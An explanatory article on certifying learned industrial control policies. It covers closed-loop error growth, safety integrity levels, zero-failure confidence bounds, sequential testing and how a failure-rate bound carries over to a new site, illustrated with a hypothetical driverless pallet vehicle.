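# Certifying learned control policies for industrial machines: from validation failure rates to new sites

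## Learned controllers, safety functions and the failure rates that matter

A learned control policy is a trained model that maps sensor readings to commands for a machine or an industrial process. Some policies are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a reward. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls the result a "policy" or "control law". Other policies are trained by imitation learning, on recordings of a person or an older controller doing the job.

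A conventional controller also turns readings into commands, but an engineer writes the rule. On a chemical reactor the rule might open the cooling valve in proportion to how far the temperature has risen above its set value. A learned policy for the same reactor could take in dozens of temperatures, pressures and flows and move several valves together, following patterns in plant records that nobody has written out as a formula. A conventional robot arm repeats taught positions, so its gripper misses a part that lies a few centimetres out of place. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, trained a two-armed robot to tip a single pill out of a bottle, using 516 demonstrations by a human operator that totalled about 1.34 hours. A conventional automated truck follows a line on the floor at fixed speeds, whereas one with a learned policy computes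 its speed and steering from camera and laser readings, so it can go round a pallet left in the aisle.

Learned controllers gain this flexibility by giving up the specification. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the two international standards bodies, says that developers can show a model meets safety requirements when its function rests on a known scientific relationship, but find this hard when it rests only on data. A fitted model gives much less reason than a formula from physics to trust its results in untested conditions. Developers therefore run the policy under chosen conditions and count its failures. An owner who then installs the machine somewhere else has to decide how far the measured failure rate still applies.

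### Small errors in a closed loop

Machines of this kind run in a closed loop, meaning that each command changes what the policy senses next. If a policy steers slightly too far left, it receives its next image from slightly too far left. That image may resemble nothing in the training data, in which case the next command is a little worse and the machine drifts further from the states its designers recorded. An image classifier's errors don't compound in this way, because mislabeling one photograph doesn't change which photograph it receives next.

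*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how many mistakes a learned policy can accumulate. Suppose the policy picks a wrong command with probability ε per step, measured on the states that the human expert visited. Over a task of T steps, the expected number of mistakes is at most T²ε, compared with Tε if one mistake never led to another. At each of the T steps there is a chance ε of a first mistake, after which the policy may enter unfamiliar states and keep making mistakes for all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. With ε at one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the bound is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not compound.

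*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports that some tasks reach that worst case, and proposes a remedy called DAgger. DAgger runs the learned policy, has the expert supply the right command for the states the policy reached, adds these to the data and retrains. Mistakes then grow roughly in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover from the policy's errors within a few steps.

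Physical machines may do worse than this, because their commands are continuous quantities like force and speed. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that for smooth, deterministic policies, the error in operation can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even in stable systems, where the effect of a single disturbance dies away. More complex policies, such as those that commit to several commands at a time, can avoid this exponential growth, and so can policies trained on demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states. In unstable systems, no method that learns only from observing the expert can avoid it.

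Proofs of this sort concern the hardest cases, and ordinary tasks can be easier. In a simulated furniture-assembly task, Zeng and colleagues found that compounding errors mattered a lot with 100 demonstrations but only modestly with 200 or more. The larger problem was that human demonstrators pause and rely on memory, while the policy received only the last two camera frames.

The error rate on recorded data is a poor estimate of the machine's failure rate. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes an often dramatic gap between the two and traces the observation back to work on automated driving in 1989. Failures are better counted per mission, meaning one complete run of the task with the policy controlling the machine. A count from one site includes any drift that conditions there cause, but not the drift that a slippery floor at another site would cause.

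### How conditions change

A site's condition mix is the set of operating conditions found there and how often each occurs, which a statistician would call a probability distribution. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, points out that learning theory offers statistical guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If a policy operates mostly in conditions that the training data covered poorly, its error can be arbitrarily large. Engineers call a policy's situation out-of-distribution when the conditions or their frequencies differ from those in its training or validation. The term covers changes that call for quite different kinds of evidence.

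Sometimes the conditions stay the same but their proportions change. Training tends to keep the overall error rate low by accepting more errors on rare cases, so the overall rate rises when those cases become common. In a medical example from the National Academies, developers train an imaging system on patients of a university hospital, and another hospital then uses it on veterans or people from rural areas. Every kind of patient at the second hospital may already appear in the training data. If the developers know the failure rate for each condition, they can at least try to recalculate the overall rate for the new mix.

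In wholly new conditions, a learned controller has no relevant experience to recombine. In an example from the same volume, a robot's grasping success drops drastically after changes to the scene or to the shape of the gripper. The volume also warns that machines in open surroundings encounter novel objects even within the conditions their designers planned for.

The physics can also change while everything looks the same. When a gripper's pads wear smooth, its usual squeeze may no longer hold a part, even though the camera image of the part is unchanged. A plant may switch to a feedstock that gives the same inlet readings but reacts faster in the vessel. The proof by Simchowitz and colleagues relies on two such systems. The demonstrations are not enough to tell them apart, and the policy that stabilizes either one fails to stabilize the other. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar images cannot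 detect this kind of change until the machine has already begun to go wrong.

### Task failure, dangerous failure and the safety function

A task failure is a mission that does not achieve its goal, whether or not it endangers anyone. A dangerous failure is one that can lead to injury or serious damage. Zeng and colleagues' simulated robots showed both kinds, caused by much the same weakness. One arm hovered over a table leg, repeatedly realigning itself until time ran out. Another, reaching for a light switch in a model kitchen, swerved towards a knob and collided. Both count equally as failures in a success rate, though only the collision could have hurt someone standing there.

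Engineers handle the second kind with safety functions. A safety function is meant to bring a machine into a safe state, or keep it there, when a specific hazardous event threatens. The standard example is stopping for a person. The failure rate a learned policy needs depends almost entirely on how the policy relates to that function. ISO/IEC sort the possibilities into usage levels. At level A1, the AI is inside the safety-related system and can make automated decisions there. At level D, it is outside and separated enough that it cannot affect the safety function. At level C, between the two, the AI is outside but has an indirect influence, for instance by changing how often the safety function has to act.

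Process plants have long kept control and safety functions separate. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a process control system regulates the pressure during normal running. A separate shutdown system, with its own pressure sensor and logic, closes a valve if the pressure passes a fixed threshold. An operator could replace the control system with a learned policy and leave the shutdown system unchanged.

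Suppose a learned policy succeeds in 95% of its missions. If it drives a robot arm inside a fence, and a conventional interlock cuts the power when somebody opens the gate, the failures mean dropped parts and lost time, which the owner can weigh against the savings. If the policy is instead responsible for stopping the arm to protect people, the same success rate means that one stop in twenty fails.

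A learned policy can rely on a conventional safety function only if that function covers the hazard in question. An interlock on a gate, for example, does not protect against a part thrown over the fence. The policy must also not trigger the function too often. Safety engineers call a function "low-demand" if it has to act once a year or less, so a shutdown system rated for low demand would no longer be in that class if a learned controller upset the pressure every month. Some machines also have no simple safe state. Lundteigen notes that certain chemical processes must run until a reaction is complete, since stopping halfway could let it run away, and that in railway signalling and much machinery the safety functions are part of normal operation. A policy that takes over such a task is part of the safety function, whether or not its developers intended this.

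### The target rates

Two standard scales limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously. Safety integrity levels (SIL) come from the general standard IEC 61508. Performance levels (PL) come from ISO 13849-1, which most machine builders use. IFA, the occupational safety institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, compares the two by dangerous failures per hour (IFA 2017).

| Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | PL | Average running time per dangerous failure |
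|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | a | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b | 100,000 to about 330,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | c | about 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4 | none | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

SIL 4 is used in railway signalling but not in ordinary machinery. A machine's designer determines the required PL by asking whether the injury would be irreversible, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long, and whether they could get out of the way.

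The upper limit for SIL 2 and PL d is one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. A safety function that failed dangerously in 5% of hour-long missions would exceed that limit by a factor of 50,000. Low-demand functions have a separate SIL scale, which counts failures per demand instead of per hour, and on that scale a 5% failure rate falls numerically within SIL 1. But nearly all safety functions in machinery operate often or continuously, and for those a 95% success rate is far too low.

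The hourly failure rates in the table suit random hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks, better than design and software faults, which standards deal with mainly through rules on how to develop and check the product. ISO/IEC define a systematic failure as one tied deterministically to a cause, which only a change of design, process or procedure can remove. Much of what goes wrong in a learned policy is of this type. If a policy misjudges grip on wet concrete, it will tend to do so whenever the concrete is wet, so its failures per hour depend on how many wet hours the site has. Heat and vibration also change a relay's failure rate, but a policy's can change with anything its sensors detect and with some things they miss. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) reports that the software section of the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for AI, so the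 standard offers little help with this problem.

### Domain, validation, certificate

The operational design domain (ODD) is the written statement of the conditions under which a system is meant to operate, such as floor types, lighting, maximum load and whether people walk there. The condition mix is how often each condition within those limits occurs at a site. Two sites can fall within the same ODD but have very different mixes.

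Validation means showing that a system is fit for its intended purpose, whereas verification means checking that it meets its specification. Certification is the formal finding, often by an outside body, that the evidence meets stated requirements. The law has its own procedures for certification and its own rules for safety functions. The National Academies observe that the approach relies on the machine working in environments similar to those its designers considered. The degree of similarity matters because trials at one site yield at best an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence, and that bound applies to the mix of conditions in those trials.

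### A pallet vehicle and two warehouses

In a hypothetical case, a driverless vehicle fetches pallets in warehouse A, and a learned policy computes its steering, speed and fork movements. Each mission, from collecting a pallet to setting it down, takes six minutes. The vehicle has completed 3,000 missions at A without a dangerous failure. Leaving a pallet in the wrong bay would count only as a task failure. The owner wants to move the vehicle to warehouse B, which has wetter floors and a ramp.

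A conventional safety function stops the vehicle for people. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a testing company's guide to the standard for driverless trucks, says that people detection and brake control must both reach PL d. The standard sets no level for steering. Formally, then, the policy is outside the safety function, and the vehicle belongs to the less demanding case.

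Warehouse B tests that arrangement in several ways. If A had occasional damp patches, the extra water at B is a familiar condition that is more common there, while the ramp is entirely new. A floor coating that looks the same but grips less would change only the physics. The guard also has gaps. The same guide lists people who step sideways into the vehicle's path as outside the standard's scope, and a sensor that detects people ahead cannot prevent a pallet from sliding off the forks on a slope. The move affects the conventional stop as well. The standard requires the truck to halt before its rigid parts touch a stationary person, and a loaded vehicle going down a wet ramp needs more distance to stop than it did on the dry, level floor at A.

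## What failure-free trials prove when conditions stay the same

If the pallet vehicle stays at warehouse A with the same policy, floors, loads and traffic, its 3,000 clean missions can rule out a high rate of dangerous failure, but they do not prove that the rate is zero. A vehicle that averages one dangerous failure per 10,000 missions has about a 74% chance of completing 3,000 without one.

### The zero-failure bound

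Let p be the probability that a mission includes a dangerous failure. Suppose that p is the same for every mission and that the outcome of one mission does not affect another. The chance of one clean mission is then 1 − p, and the chance of n clean missions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make a long clean record very unlikely. The tester picks a small probability δ in advance, such as 5%, and finds the value of p at which the record would have had exactly that chance:

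(1 − p)ⁿ = δ, which gives p = 1 − δ^(1/n)

After n trials without a failure, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate p at confidence 1 − δ is 1 − δ^(1/n), because at any higher rate a clean record would have been less likely than δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, whose natural logarithm is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give exact values of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50, compared with 15% and 6% from the approximation. The numerator in the approximation is 4.6 at 99% confidence and 2.3 at 90%.

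For the pallet vehicle, the bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000 per mission. The vehicle completes ten six-minute missions an hour, so the bound is 1 in 100 per running hour. The upper limit for SIL 2 and PL d is one in a million per hour, which is 10,000 times lower. Demonstrating that rate would take about 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years for one vehicle running day and night. The policy doesn't formally have to meet that limit, but showing that it could replace the conventional stop for people would take this much testing.

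The 95% means that the method gives a bound below the true failure rate at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this vehicle's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 missions. A Bayesian calculation can give that probability, but it requires a starting belief about the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, chose one meant to represent complete ignorance. With that starting belief, a system that has run t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running another t hours without failure. After its 300 failure-free hours, the vehicle has a 50% chance of another 300 and a 1 in 11 chance of another 3,000.

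### When some trials fail

The same reasoning works if there are failures in the record. With k failures in n trials, the tester looks for the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have had probability δ:

Σ (j = 0 to k) C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials out of n. Solving the equation numerically for p gives the Clopper–Pearson bound. When k = 0, the equation reduces to the earlier formula. One dangerous failure in the vehicle's 3,000 missions would have raised the bound from 1.0 to about 1.6 per thousand. The vehicle would then have needed about 4,700 missions in total, with no further failures, to bring the bound back to 1.0.

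GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) propose this bound in *CORE-RL* as an acceptance test for buyers who can't inspect a policy's code. They calculated how many episodes (complete runs of a task) a buyer must test to show with 90% confidence that a policy fails at most 5% of the time.

| Failures observed | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
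| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

The number of episodes needed to certify a policy rises steeply as its observed failure rate approaches the allowed limit. In trials on simulated robots, with 10,000 episodes per setting, one policy for a small car failed in 4.6% of episodes. It was rejected because the upper bound on its failure rate, 5.1%, exceeded the limit.

The researchers counted an episode as failed if the policy missed its goal or used up a fixed allowance of unsafe behavior. The two kinds of failure also need separate counts, because one policy for a walking robot missed its goal in only 1.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety allowance in 99.8%. The bound applies only to the conditions of the trials. On a navigation task, a policy that passed with a 2.9% failure rate failed in 38.9% of episodes after the testers added random noise to its sensor readings, scaled to 5%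 of each sensor's range.

### The case against proving ultra-high reliability by testing

Some industries need much lower failure rates than SIL 2 allows. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for a critical system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

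In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a slightly stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target runs for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for a first failure to 114 years.

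Fixing faults as they appear makes a program more reliable, but further improvement takes more and more testing because frequent faults turn up first and rare ones are left. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement from repairs using published data on six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a military command system, where nearly twelve times as much testing led to less than a fourfold increase in the mean time to failure.

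### Prior evidence, fleets and redundancy

Nobody has refuted this arithmetic. The replies to it bring in evidence from somewhere other than the test.

Engineers seldom start from complete ignorance. They may know that the same team has built good systems before with the same methods. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure on the next project is still 1 in 12. Even this assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and they knew of no accepted measure of similarity for software. Prior evidence therefore helps with modest targets, but a thousand hours of testing can justify belief in a median time to failure of a million hours only if the engineers more or less believed that figure before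 testing.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back after twenty years and put more weight on another kind of prior evidence. They argue that good development practice and formal proof bear on the probability that a program has no faults at all, and not directly on its failure rate. That probability could be high for a few lines of shutdown logic. It is hard to see how anyone could argue the same for a policy that interprets camera images. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can carry out. Faster computers have since made very long tests on emulated hardware feasible, though the result depends on whether the test equipment is sound and recognizes every failure.

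Fleets can gather hours much faster than a single machine. If 342 pallet vehicles ran for a year without a dangerous failure, they would supply the 3 million hours, provided they all ran the same version of the policy in the same mix of conditions and somebody recorded every failure. Telephone companies learned this way that their switches were extremely reliable. The US Bell system's switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. For a safety claim, the drawback is that people work near the machines while the evidence is being gathered. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that regulators could openly accept a less stringent requirement for the early life of some systems, which would be a political decision about acceptable risk.

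Redundancy can make failures much rarer, but how much depends on whether the redundant programs fail independently. Suppose three programs vote on every command, and each is wrong on one input in a million. At one input per second, the trio fails about once in 100 million hours if the programs fail independently. Without independence, by Butler and Finelli's calculation, it could fail as often as about once in 100 hours. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard, and different programmers tend to get the same ones wrong. Two policies trained on the same recordings would presumably share even more of their weaknesses.

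A complex channel is easier to defend when a very simple one backs it up. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how to assess such a pair by multiplying the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand by the probability that the simple channel contains any fault. If the first is 1 in 1,000 and the second 1 in 100, the probability that the pair fails on a demand is at most 1 in 100,000. The pallet vehicle's conventional stop could serve as the simple channel, but only for hazards it can detect. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop asks whether the software itself needs the extreme rate, given that testing can't establish it.

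### The tables in IEC 61508-7

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 uses the zero-failure bound to tabulate how long software must run without failure to support each SIL. The figures below are for 95% confidence, and those for 99% are about 50% larger.

| SIL | Clean hours, functions in frequent or continuous use | Clean demands, low-demand functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 million | 300 |
| 2 | 30 million | 3,000 |
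| 3 | 300 million | 30,000 |
| 4 | 3 billion | 300,000 |

The annex uses the strict end of each SIL band, so 3 million clean hours count here for SIL 1, even though they would put the vehicle's bound exactly on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. The vehicle's 3,000 clean missions do not amount to SIL 2 under the right-hand column, because a mission is not a demand on a low-demand function.

The confidence figures hold only if the test inputs occur in the same proportions as the inputs in use, the runs are independent and the tester detects every failure. The formula works for any mix of inputs that testing and use share. This seems to be a common source of confusion. Ladkin (2015) reports in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* having recently heard reliability experts give wrong answers about which input distributions the figures cover.

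The method has a good record where engineers can reproduce the conditions of use. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* mentions its success in assessing protection systems for UK nuclear power plants. The annex recommends the method particularly for operating systems, software libraries and compilers. This is odd, because every customer uses these differently. Littlewood and Strigini call it a truism that an operating system's reliability varies greatly from site to site. Ladkin (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, concludes from the recommendation that the annex needs revising.

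According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at SIL 4, even though Part 7 states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. At SIL 4, the table requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 machine-years. The annex warns that only people competent in statistical analysis should use its techniques, in a passage quoted by exida's *Determining Software Safety*.

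### Stopping early, and tests designed for it

All these bounds assume that the tester chose the number of trials in advance. If a developer who needs 45 clean episodes instead restarts the count after every failure and stops at the first run of 45, a policy that fails 10% of the time, twice the permitted rate, will eventually pass. This takes about 1,100 episodes on average.

It is easy to make a milder version of this mistake in good faith. GS and colleagues suggest that buyers save effort by adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible. Suppose a buyer uses their figures and accepts the policy at the first of three checks it passes: no failures after 45 episodes, at most one after 77, or at most two after 105. A policy that fails exactly 5% of the time has the intended 10% chance of passing the first check, but about an 18% chance of passing at least one of the three.

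A sequential test lets the tester check the results after every trial, because its stopping rule accounts for the repeated checks. The classic version, which Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, compares two hypotheses. For example, a tester might consider a 1% failure rate acceptable and a 5% rate unacceptable, and tolerate a 10% risk of error in either direction. The tester keeps a running ratio of the results' probability at a 5% failure rate to their probability at a 1% rate. Each trial without a failure multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.99, and each failure multiplies it by 5. The tester accepts the policy when the ratio falls to 1/9 and rejects it when the ratio reaches 9.

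A policy with no failures is accepted after 54 episodes, and each failure adds about 39 to that total. A policy that fails twice in the first 26 episodes is rejected. A fixed test with the same error risks needs 105 episodes. Sequential testing can therefore take far fewer episodes, especially when a policy is clearly good or clearly bad. It helps little in certifying very low failure rates, because even a perfect policy needs a failure-free run of roughly the usual length.

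### Changing the policy and comparing versions

Developers usually want to repair a policy after a failure, but the old test record doesn't describe the repaired policy. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and they see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the new version for a long time without a failure. Retraining a neural network is a particularly drastic fix because it can change the network's response to every input, including those it used to handle well. It is therefore safe to count failure-free trials from zero again after a repair, rather than carry over the old total.

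The owner may settle for asking whether the new version is better than the old one, but that takes more trials than most people expect. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. That allows a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting the real one. A rough formula shows where the number comes from:

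n ≈ 7.85 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353

The factor 7.85 reflects the two error rates, the bracket measures how much the results vary, and the denominator is the square of the gap. Halving the gap therefore roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. Rare failures require very large numbers of trials. To detect a doubling of the dangerous failure rate from 1 to 2 per thousand missions, the owner would need about 23,500 missions with each version.

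Robotics studies rarely run close to this many trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands. Among those that reported how many real trials they ran per condition, the most common number was ten. With ten trials and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way, according to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark. With a hundred trials, it falls to about 10 points.

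Comparing two policies takes fewer trials if both start from the same positions, because the tester can concentrate on the pairs in which one succeeded and the other failed. Abuelsamen estimates that detecting a 20-point gap takes 57 matched pairs, assuming that the policies disagree in 30% of them. Sequential tests can also reduce the number of trials, and Gao and colleagues cite one that saved up to 32% with no loss of accuracy. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to graded scores, which give partial credit for progress. Abuelsamen reports a case in which graded scoring established a gap in 18 trials, while pass-or-fail scoring needed 80. Graded scores are useful for comparing task performance, but partial credit for moving a pallet halfway reveals little about how often the vehicle endangers somebody.

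### Missions, days, objects and sites

The assumption most likely to fail at an industrial site is that trials are independent. GS and colleagues make trials independent by resetting their simulator to a new random state before each episode, but a factory doesn't reset between jobs. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a framework for simulating industrial robot work, shows that if jobs are independent, a policy that succeeds in 95% of them completes 20 in a row 36% of the time. If a badly placed part also obstructs the next job, that calculation no longer holds, and the tester should treat the whole run as one trial.

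Suppose the vehicle at warehouse A drove 100 missions a day for 30 days. A dangerous failure might depend mainly on something that lasts all day, such as damp air on the concrete or a dirty lens. In the extreme case, if the day's conditions determined every outcome, the owner would have 30 trials rather than 3,000, and the bound would be that at most 9.5% of days are dangerous. The effective number of trials is probably somewhere between 30 and 3,000. The owner can't tell where from the 3,000 clean missions alone, because without any failures there is no way to see whether they cluster by day.

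Missed failures weaken the bound as well. If observers notice only half of the dangerous failures, say because a pallet that slips and settles again looks normal from a distance, the bound doubles to 1 in 500 missions.

What counts as one trial also depends on the claim. For claims about objects a robot has never handled, Abuelsamen argues that the number of objects matters more than the number of attempts, and asks for 93 objects to estimate a success rate to within 10 percentage points. A thousand attempts with one box would provide very little evidence about other boxes. For a claim about warehouses in general, each warehouse is one trial. The zero-failure formula with n = 1 gives a bound of 95%, so after its clean record at A, the vehicle could still fail dangerously at up to 95% of similar warehouses. Getting the bound below 10% would take clean records at 29 warehouses, chosen at random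 from those where the owner might use the vehicle.

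## How far a failure-rate bound carries to a changed environment

If each warehouse counts as a single trial, the vehicle's clean record at warehouse A supports almost no claim about warehouse B. The record becomes more useful once the owner knows which conditions the two sites share and how often each occurs.

### Breaking the failure rate down by condition

Suppose every mission takes place in exactly one of several conditions, such as a dry floor or a wet floor. Let aᵢ be the share of A's missions in condition i, bᵢ the share at B, and qᵢ the probability of a dangerous failure on a mission in that condition. Each site's failure rate is then the sum, over all conditions, of the condition's frequency times the failure rate in it:

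p_A = Σ aᵢqᵢ and p_B = Σ bᵢqᵢ

Both sums use the same qᵢ. This is a strong assumption, because it means a wet floor is exactly as dangerous for the policy at B as at A. Statisticians call a change that meets this assumption covariate shift, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) defines as a change in the inputs that leaves the distribution of outcomes for any given input the same.

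Let M be the largest of the ratios bᵢ/aᵢ. Each term in B's sum is at most M times the matching term in A's, so

p_B = Σ (bᵢ/aᵢ) × aᵢqᵢ ≤ M × p_A

Suppose 2% of missions at A and 30% at B run on wet floors, and the rest run on dry floors. The ratio of B's share to A's is 15 for wet floors and about 0.7 for dry ones, so M is 15. The 95% bound from the 3,000 clean missions rises from 0.1% at A to 1.5% at B.

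A more direct calculation gives the same answer. Only 60 of the 3,000 missions were on wet floors. By the zero-failure bound, 60 missions without a failure rule out a wet-floor failure rate above about 5%, and 30% of 5% is 1.5%. The policy may well fail much less than 5% of the time on wet floors, but 60 missions are too few to show it.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out this method for nuclear protection systems, which must shut a reactor down after any of several kinds of incident. They interpret M as the factor by which the number of relevant tests is reduced. Dividing 3,000 missions by 15 leaves 200 in B's mix, with all 60 wet missions and 140 dry ones. The other 2,800 dry missions do not improve the bound for B.

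The bound can be sensitive to changes in the mix of demands. In the paper's example, a system passes 3,000 tests covering five kinds of demand, but only six tests cover the rarest kind. If that kind's share rises from 0.2% to 10.2% in use, the 95% bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 4.0%. The ratio method gives 5.1%, which is conservative. An earlier published formula for the same problem gives only 0.2%, about a twentieth of the correct figure.

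### Adding trials where they count

The owner can use the same arithmetic to decide which trials to add. Getting the bound at B back down to 0.1% requires 3,000 missions in B's mix, or 900 wet and 2,100 dry. The vehicle has already completed enough dry missions but needs 840 more wet ones. These would take under nine days at 100 missions a day, and the vehicle could run them in a deliberately wetted aisle at A if the water there resembles the water at B.

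In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 300 extra tests of the rarest kind of demand reduce the bound from 4.0% to 0.22%. With 300 extra tests of every kind, the bound stays at 0.1% as long as no kind's share rises by more than ten percentage points. Dietterich similarly recommends that developers deliberately collect training data from every scenario. An owner who knows nothing about B's mix would need 3,000 clean missions in each condition, because any one condition might make up all of B's missions.

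The result also depends on how finely the owner divides the conditions. "Wet" might mean damp patches at A and standing water at B. Suppose 3 of the 60 wet missions at A crossed standing water and 10% of B's missions do. M is then 100 and the bound for B is 10%, compared with 1.5% under the coarser division. The 1.5% bound is valid only if standing water is no more dangerous than the mixture of damp and flooded floors at A. Finer categories make the assumption of equal failure rates easier to believe but leave fewer trials in each. There doesn't seem to be a general rule for how fine the categories should be.

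An owner who wants a separate guarantee for each condition also needs more data. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculated how much for AI systems that act only when a prediction looks reliable enough. If the true error rate is 5% and the permitted rate is 10%, an 80% chance of certifying a single group takes 179 examples. Certifying fifty groups together takes 450 examples per group.

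### Conditions that A never had

If B has a ramp and A has none, the ramp's ratio is infinite and the first bound fails. A second bound uses the total variation distance between the two mixes. To calculate it, take every condition that is more common at B than at A and add up the differences. A failure rate can't exceed 100%, so the additional missions in those conditions can raise the overall rate by at most their own share:

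p_B − p_A = Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ)qᵢ ≤ total variation distance

*Dual-Frontier* (2026), a paper on when an AI agent can rely on its internal model of the world, uses the general version of this inequality, which holds for any quantity between zero and a fixed maximum.

For the wet floors, the distance is 30% minus 2%, or 28%, and the bound for B is 28.1%. This is far worse than 1.5% because it allows for the policy failing on every additional wet mission. A's record already rules that out, since a policy that always failed on wet floors would have failed 60 times at A.

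A's record contains no such evidence for a ramp. Suppose 5% of B's missions use the ramp and the rest have A's mix. A's data cannot exclude a dangerous failure on every ramp mission, so the bound on B's rate of dangerous failures is 5.1%. More clean missions at A could bring it down to 5% but no further. Engineers may have good reasons to expect the vehicle to cope with a ramp, but they cannot get those reasons from the count of clean missions.

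*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) combines the two bounds by capping the ratio and adding the probability of meeting a situation whose ratio exceeds the cap. If B has both the wet floors and the ramp, the owner can set the cap at 15 and add 5% for the ramp, which gives a bound of 15 × 0.1% + 5% = 6.5%.

Quantities that vary continuously can make M infinite even when nothing looks new. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) points out that two bell curves of equal width but different centers generally have an unbounded ratio. If pallets at B are heavier than at A by one standard deviation on average, then a load three standard deviations above A's average is about 12 times as common at B, and a load five above is 90 times as common. If a weight limit makes the vehicle refuse loads more than three standard deviations above A's average, M is about 12.

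### Changes that the frequencies miss

A new floor coating with less grip could make the policy fail far more often while leaving every frequency the same, so that M is 1 and the total variation distance is zero. Comparing frequencies cannot detect this change, because only the qᵢ have changed.

He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, discuss a well-known machine-learning bound that partly accounts for a change of environment. Under this bound, a classifier's error in a new setting is at most the sum of its error in the old setting, a measure of how much the inputs differ, and the lowest combined error that any single classifier could achieve in both settings. The last term is large if the two settings require different answers to the same input. For robots, He and Xu treat the bound as an analogy and "not a control guarantee", partly because robots run in a closed loop.

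The closed loop also limits what can serve as a condition. Whether the floor is wet doesn't depend on the policy, but how often the vehicle is ten centimetres off its path depends on both the policy and the floor. The owner should therefore define conditions by outside circumstances and keep counting whole missions. The record still applies to only one version of the policy. According to *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), the same is true of a safety margin calibrated on that version's runs.

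Comparing the sites command by command would give a much weaker result. *Dual-Frontier* considers two policies that choose different actions with probability at most δ at each step. By step t, the total variation distance between their state distributions can reach t × δ. The same argument applies to one policy under slightly different physics. If the vehicle issues ten commands a second, it issues 3,600 in a six-minute mission. If the floor at B changes the outcome of only one command in 10,000, the bound grows to 36% by the end of the mission.

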